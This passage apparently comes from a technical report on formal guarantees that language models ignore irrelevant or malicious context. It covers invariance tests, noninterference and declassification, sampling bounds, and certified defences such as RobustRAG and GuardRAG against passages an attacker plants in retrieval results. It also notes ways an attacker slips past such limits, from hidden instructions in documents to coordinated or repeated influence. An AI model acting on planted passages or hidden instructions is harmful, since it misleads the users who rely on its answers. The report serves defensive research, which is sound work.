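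The researchers trained BERT with a penalty for departing from one condition or the other. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a hidden signal correlated with a product's rating, then reversed the signal. The reversal changed 1.4% of the predicted labels with the penalty that matched the causal structure, and at best 2.8% with the other penalty. On real reviews, the wrong penalty could make a model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

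A model can also pass a statistical test for invariance without being invariant. Suppose half of favourable reviews and half of unfavourable reviews have an even number of words. A model predicts "helpful" for favourable reviews with an even number of words and for unfavourable reviews with an odd number. It predicts "helpful" for half of each group, so the distribution of predictions is the same for both. Yet reversing a review's opinion while keeping the same number of words always reverses the model's prediction.

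Inserted text is easier to test than opinions in reviews, because a tester can create both versions by adding or deleting the sentence. The harder problem is that invariance can throw away useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore that detail, because a less enthusiastic reviewer would have left it out. Veitch's group proved that such a model can do worse than necessary, because it excludes this information even if it is useful everywhere. They also say it isn't obvious how to extend their method to question answering.

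### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, wanted a simple way to state that one group of users cannot affect what another group sees. Let w be the sequence of commands that all users give a computer, and out(w, u) what user u sees afterwards. Let P(w) be the same sequence with one group's commands deleted. That group does not interfere with u if

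out(w, u) = out(P(w), u) for every sequence w

Suppose the policy forbids anyone who can create, change or delete a certain file from interfering with u in this way. If the file did not exist at the start, the computer must always report to u that it doesn't exist, no matter how often others have written to it.

This is insertion invariance, except that it depends on the source of the text instead of the reference answer g. It treats each sentence in a model's input as a command and records who supplied it. If a sentence s comes from a barred source, then f(c + s, q) must equal f(c, q) for every context c. A tester needs no answer key because the rule does not use g. Any change in the model's answer is a violation, even a change from wrong to right.

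The rule suits text that should have no influence, such as another customer's chat history included in the input by mistake. It is too blunt for the apple problem, where the same narrator mentions both the peaches and the gift, and for the recruiter's CV scoring, where the candidate's qualifications and the hidden instruction arrive in the same document.

Goguen and Meseguer also defined a conditional version, in which a user's commands have no effect unless someone with the authority has granted permission. Similarly, a company could let a customer's statement affect a refund only after an employee had confirmed it. The mathematics does not determine which rules to choose. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages: finding out what a community needs, stating it formally, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They write that only verification is purely mathematical.

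#### Checking pairs of runs

Noninterference is a hyperproperty because it compares each run with the one that lacks the deleted commands. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement "k-safety" if at most k runs, each observed for a finite time, are enough to prove any violation. For a deterministic model, insertion invariance and responsiveness are both 2-safety, because the runs on c and c + s are enough to prove a failure if the tester knows whether the reference answer changed.

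Clarkson and Schneider proved that checking a k-safety requirement on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety requirement on k copies run side by side. In principle, a verifier could treat two copies of a language model as one program and look for a single bad run. The theorem doesn't make this practical for a model with billions of parameters, and the verifier would still need g.

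A single pair of runs can disprove insertion invariance, but a few distracted answers cannot disprove a claim about a model's average accuracy over unlimited inputs. Clarkson and Schneider give the similar example of a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. No finite number of slow runs can show that a system violates this requirement, because enough fast runs could still bring the mean down.

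Randomness can also hide a dependence. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original allowed, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, a language model's possible answers may be 12 and 16 both with and without the peaches. If its designers make it always choose the most likely answer, it may answer 12 without the peaches and 16 with them.

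### Permitting some influence

Few useful systems can block all influence. A payroll program must keep salaries secret but may need to publish their average. Security researchers call such deliberate release "declassification". Sabelfeld and Sands show in *Declassification* that many declassification rules have the same form: if the permitted information is the same for two secrets, the program's public output must also be the same. For example, if a program s may reveal only whether a secret number is even or odd, then s(m) must equal s(n) whenever m and n are both even or both odd.

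The same form works for context. Let e(c) be the information in the context that may influence the answer. The rule is then

if e(c) = e(c′), then f(c, q) = f(c′, q)

For the apple problem, e(c) could be the number of apples that Elsa and Anna each end up with. Adding the peaches leaves e(c) unchanged, so the model's answer must not change, but it may change when the gift is added because the gift changes e(c). Strictly, distraction concerns unwanted influence on a result, not leaked secrets. In security, permitting such influence is called "endorsement", which Sabelfeld and Sands describe as the dual of declassification.

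The rule permits the output to change but doesn't require it to, so a program that always prints "12" satisfies it. Responsiveness therefore has to be a separate requirement.

A permission can also allow more than its author intended. Suppose a program may release a scrambled version of a password. If every password has a different scrambled version, the rule also lets the program release the password itself, because each scrambled version corresponds to only one password. Likewise, permission to use "a summary of the document" excludes nothing if every document has a different summary.

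Repeated use creates another gap. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who chooses which four can collect the whole number over several purchases. Similarly, limiting how much a document can influence each step of an agent's work would not limit its total influence over many steps.

The biggest difficulty is writing e, because a program that can read a story and work out how many apples each child ends up with has nearly answered the question. If e(c) is the reference answer, the rule requires only that the model's answer depend on the context through the reference answer, so a model whose answer is always one too high satisfies it.

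### Why a two-sided requirement needs the answer key

For yes-or-no questions, we can state exactly how much of the answer key the pair of requirements contains. The argument is elementary and is this report's own, though Tramèr and colleagues proved a closely related result for image labels.

For a question whose answer is yes or no in every context, let f be the model's answer and g the reference answer. Two contexts are linked if a single insertion turns one into the other. Suppose f changes across a link exactly when g does, so that the model has both insertion invariance and responsiveness. If the links connect all the contexts, directly or through others, then f either equals g in every context or is the opposite of g in every context.

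To prove this, mark each context "agree" if f = g there and "disagree" if not. Across any link, either both answers flip or neither does. Since there are only two possible answers, the mark stays the same in both cases. The links connect every context to every other, so all the marks are the same.

Take the question of whether Elsa and Anna have more than 12 apples between them.

| Context | Reference answer | First possible model | Second possible model |
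|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | No | No | Yes |
| With the peaches | No | No | Yes |
| With the gift | Yes | Yes | No |
| With both | Yes | Yes | No |

No other pattern of answers meets both requirements. One correct answer in any of the four contexts rules out the second model.

Anyone who knows which insertions change the reference answer, and knows that answer in one context, can therefore work it out in all of them. For 1,000 connected contexts, a full answer key contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and a full list of which insertions matter contains 999 independent ones. A complete specification of relevance is thus about as complex as the answers it was meant to help a model find.

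Tramèr's group used a similar argument for their result about distance measures. Anyone who had a measure that always matched the true labels could classify any new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each kind of object and giving the image the label of the nearest example.

The yes-or-no result assumes that there are only two possible answers and that all the contexts are linked. With three or more possible answers, the two requirements determine less about the model's answers. If the reference answers to three contexts in a row are 12, 16 and 12, a model that answers 1, 2 and 3 changes its answer whenever it should but is never right. If some contexts have no clear answer, as with the donated loaves, removing them may split the rest into separate groups. The model could then be right throughout one group and wrong throughout another.

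Nearly meeting the requirements also guarantees much less than meeting them. In a sequence of 1,001 contexts, each made by adding one sentence to the previous one, a model whose answer changes only at the middle insertion handles the other 999 insertions correctly but gives the wrong answer in about half the contexts. This example depends on the contexts forming a single line. If many different insertions connect the contexts, a model must fail on more insertions to be wrong that often.

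The result applies to a specification that covers every context. An ordinary test with 200 pairs of contexts needs at most 400 reference answers, which people can supply, but the test can only estimate how often the model fails.

### Ways to avoid writing the whole key

A guarantee could cover only insertions that everyone can see are harmless. For example, we can tell without an answer key that adding 30,000 blank spaces doesn't change the total number of apples. Such a guarantee would be useful because Du's group found that spaces lowered some models' accuracy. However, it would not cover the kiwi example or provide any evidence of responsiveness.

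Widening the guarantee with a convenient measure, such as the length of the insertion, can go wrong, as Tramèr's experiments with images show. Each image has a smallest change that gives it a different true label. If a guarantee covers only changes smaller than that, larger harmless changes may still fool the model. If it covers larger ones, the model must keep the old label for some images whose true label has changed. No limit avoids both problems when the measure of size doesn't match meaning. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple measures exactly the same as adding random noise that people can't see.

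The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. When the largest changes were allowed, their program's changes led people to see a different digit in 37% of images, and their handmade changes did so in 88%. On the program's successful changes, an ordinary network's labels matched people's 51% of the time. The labels from five networks built to resist small changes matched only 8% to 27% of the time, although some of these networks were not built for this kind of change. For the network with a mathematical guarantee, the paper's detailed results show a 63% match on the program's images, slightly higher than the 60% reported in its introduction.

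Too much invariance can go unnoticed because ordinary test sets lack the cases that would expose it. For example, the number of bright pixels can help identify an 8 in a set of digit images and hardly changes under small alterations, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Similarly, a reading system that skips the last sentence of a passage can score well on a test if no question depends on that sentence.

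These percentages apply only to small images of digits, which the researchers chose because no other image task had models with strong resistance to such changes. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The effect could be much larger or smaller in text, though a limit based on length or topic would have the same flaw.

Another option is to generate the problems. GSM-DC's program tracks which quantities depend on which, so it can produce any number of relevant and irrelevant insertions with correct labels. The labels still require an answer key, but the program creates it with little effort. This is very useful for testing and training, though a model that succeeds on such problems may still misread ordinary prose, where nobody has specified the dependencies.

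Testers can also ask people or other models whether an insertion matters. For a yes-or-no question, a judge who is always right about this could work out the answer in every context from the correct answer in one. A judge is therefore most useful when it is better at the task than the model under test, or has more time. Judges that are no better may share the model's mistakes, which was the main weakness of the audit of NoOp clauses.

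### Guarantees for language models

#### Bounds from random samples

A tester who cannot cover every context can describe a large collection of prompts, draw some at random and calculate a bound on the failure rate. *Lumos* (2025) includes specifications that a program can use to generate such prompts. In one, the program picks a drug from a medical knowledge graph, along with one disease it treats and another for which it is harmful. The prompt contains some information about all three, and the model has to choose the drug from four options. The distractors here are the three wrong options, but the same approach would work with irrelevant passages.

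Suppose a model correctly answers 300 prompts drawn at random from the collection. If its true success rate on the collection were below 99%, this would happen less than 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%. This is a strong result for a user whose prompts resemble the collection, but a weak one against an attacker who needs only one failure, because a 1% failure rate could still mean 10,000 failures in a million prompts.

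A model's random choice of words adds further uncertainty. *BEAVER* (2025) limits this uncertainty for any single prompt by exploring the tree of possible outputs and tracking how much of the total probability it has covered. If outputs with a total probability of 90% have the desired property, 4% lack it and 6% are unexplored, the chance of a good output is guaranteed to be between 90% and 96%. In tests on three safety tasks and five open models, BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than a sampling-based method did, with less computation.

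Similar bounds could measure distraction, although those tasks did not. If a model's chance of answering 12 is between 90% and 96% without the peaches and between 40% and 50% with them, the peaches have certainly lowered it. That would prove a failure for one pair of prompts, but the result for a whole collection would still depend on which prompts the tester drew.

#### Isolating passages and combining the answers

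*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method designed to guarantee robustness against any passage an attacker might add to the search results. It assumes that the attacker can add a limited number of passages, with any content and in any position. Because nobody can test every such passage, RobustRAG splits the search results into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one group.

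The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with one passage per group, so ten passages give ten votes. An attacker who adds one passage pushes the lowest-ranked original out of the top ten, leaving nine original votes. If six are for Everest, two are for K2 and one abstains, a single malicious vote cannot change the winner. In general, with k′ malicious passages, the result is safe if the winner leads by more than k′ votes, whatever the malicious passages contain.

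Free text needs another step, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different strings. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those whose count falls below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. To certify the result, a program works out which keywords will always survive, which never can, and which the attacker could push over the threshold. It tries every combination of the keywords the attacker could affect and keeps the worst final answer. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, it certifies nothing.

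For longer answers, a second version adds up the next-word probabilities from the separate groups. Each probability is at most 1, so one malicious group can add at most 1 to any word's total. When no word has a clear lead, the system uses the word the model would choose without any passages.

On the news questions in RealtimeQA, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It certified a correct answer for 38% of the questions. It may also withstand attacks on many of the others, but the method cannot prove it. RobustRAG lowered the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%. The experiments mostly allowed one malicious passage out of ten and used models from 2023 or earlier.

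This guarantee covers correctness, which is more than invariance, but its calculation uses a fixed reference answer and assumes that no added passage should change it. That assumption is reasonable for settled facts but poor for news. Suppose nine old articles name a former minister and one new article names the successor. Voting protects the outdated name from the correction just as it would protect a correct name from a false article. The method deliberately ignores dates because an attacker can forge them.

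#### When two passages must be combined

Isolation also separates facts that belong together. If the passages about Plan B's refunds and Marta's plan land in different groups, the model never processes both facts together. RobustRAG instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when it finds no relevant information, so it may give that reply for both groups. The lamp and door example would have the same problem.

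Larger groups are more likely to keep two given passages together, but they weaken the guarantee. If ten passages are split into adjacent pairs, two given passages in random positions fall into the same pair one time in nine. With two groups of five, they fall into the same group four times in nine, but one malicious passage can then corrupt half the votes. Xiang and colleagues describe group size as a trade-off between good answers and robustness.

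Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose the only genuine passage about Marta's plan states Plan B, and an attacker adds one that states Plan C. The input would be identical if the genuine passage stated Plan C and the attacker's stated Plan B. No system can be right in both cases from the passages alone. This is why Xiang's group consider the task meaningful only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones.

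But isolation can lose answers that the evidence supports. Suppose three passages state that Plan B includes refunds, three others state that Marta is on Plan B, and one malicious passage denies the refund. A model that reads all seven together has good evidence for each fact. If it reads each passage separately, it may abstain six times and give the false answer once. Keyword counting could recover the answer if the model reported "Plan B" and "refunds" instead of abstaining, but the instruction discourages this. The published tests used news questions, Google queries and biographies, none of which mainly tests linking facts.

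#### Later methods

*PRA-RAG* (2026) provides a certified upper limit on how far malicious passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence. Its stated goal is to minimise successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a level the user chooses, since a system that always refused to answer could never be misled. But limiting the shift in meaning does not guarantee a correct answer, because a wrong statement that 16 apples remain is very close in most respects to a correct statement that 12 remain.

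*RAGSentinel* (2026) also offers a certifiable method based on consensus. The method passes one "trusted context" to the model, which should at least let the model combine the passages that remain.

Passages may agree because an attacker planted them. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar passages and removes groups that look suspicious, because an attacker who plants several passages tends to make them alike. This defence reduced successful attacks in experiments on three question sets and six models, but it has no formal certificate. It may miss an attack that uses only a few passages, and it may remove honest passages that closely agree, which voting would count as strong support. The paper leaves open how to tell malicious coordination from legitimate agreement.

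A more modest approach is to certify only what happens after the model has read the text. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for the structured calculations that software performs on a model's output, and takes the output as given. A model could, for example, translate a word problem into a graph of quantities like those in GSM-DC, and a program could then prove that no path leads from the peaches to the total. The proof would be valid for the graph but wouldn't show that the graph matches the story. In the kiwi problem, the dispute is over whether the graph should have an arrow from the five small kiwis to the total.
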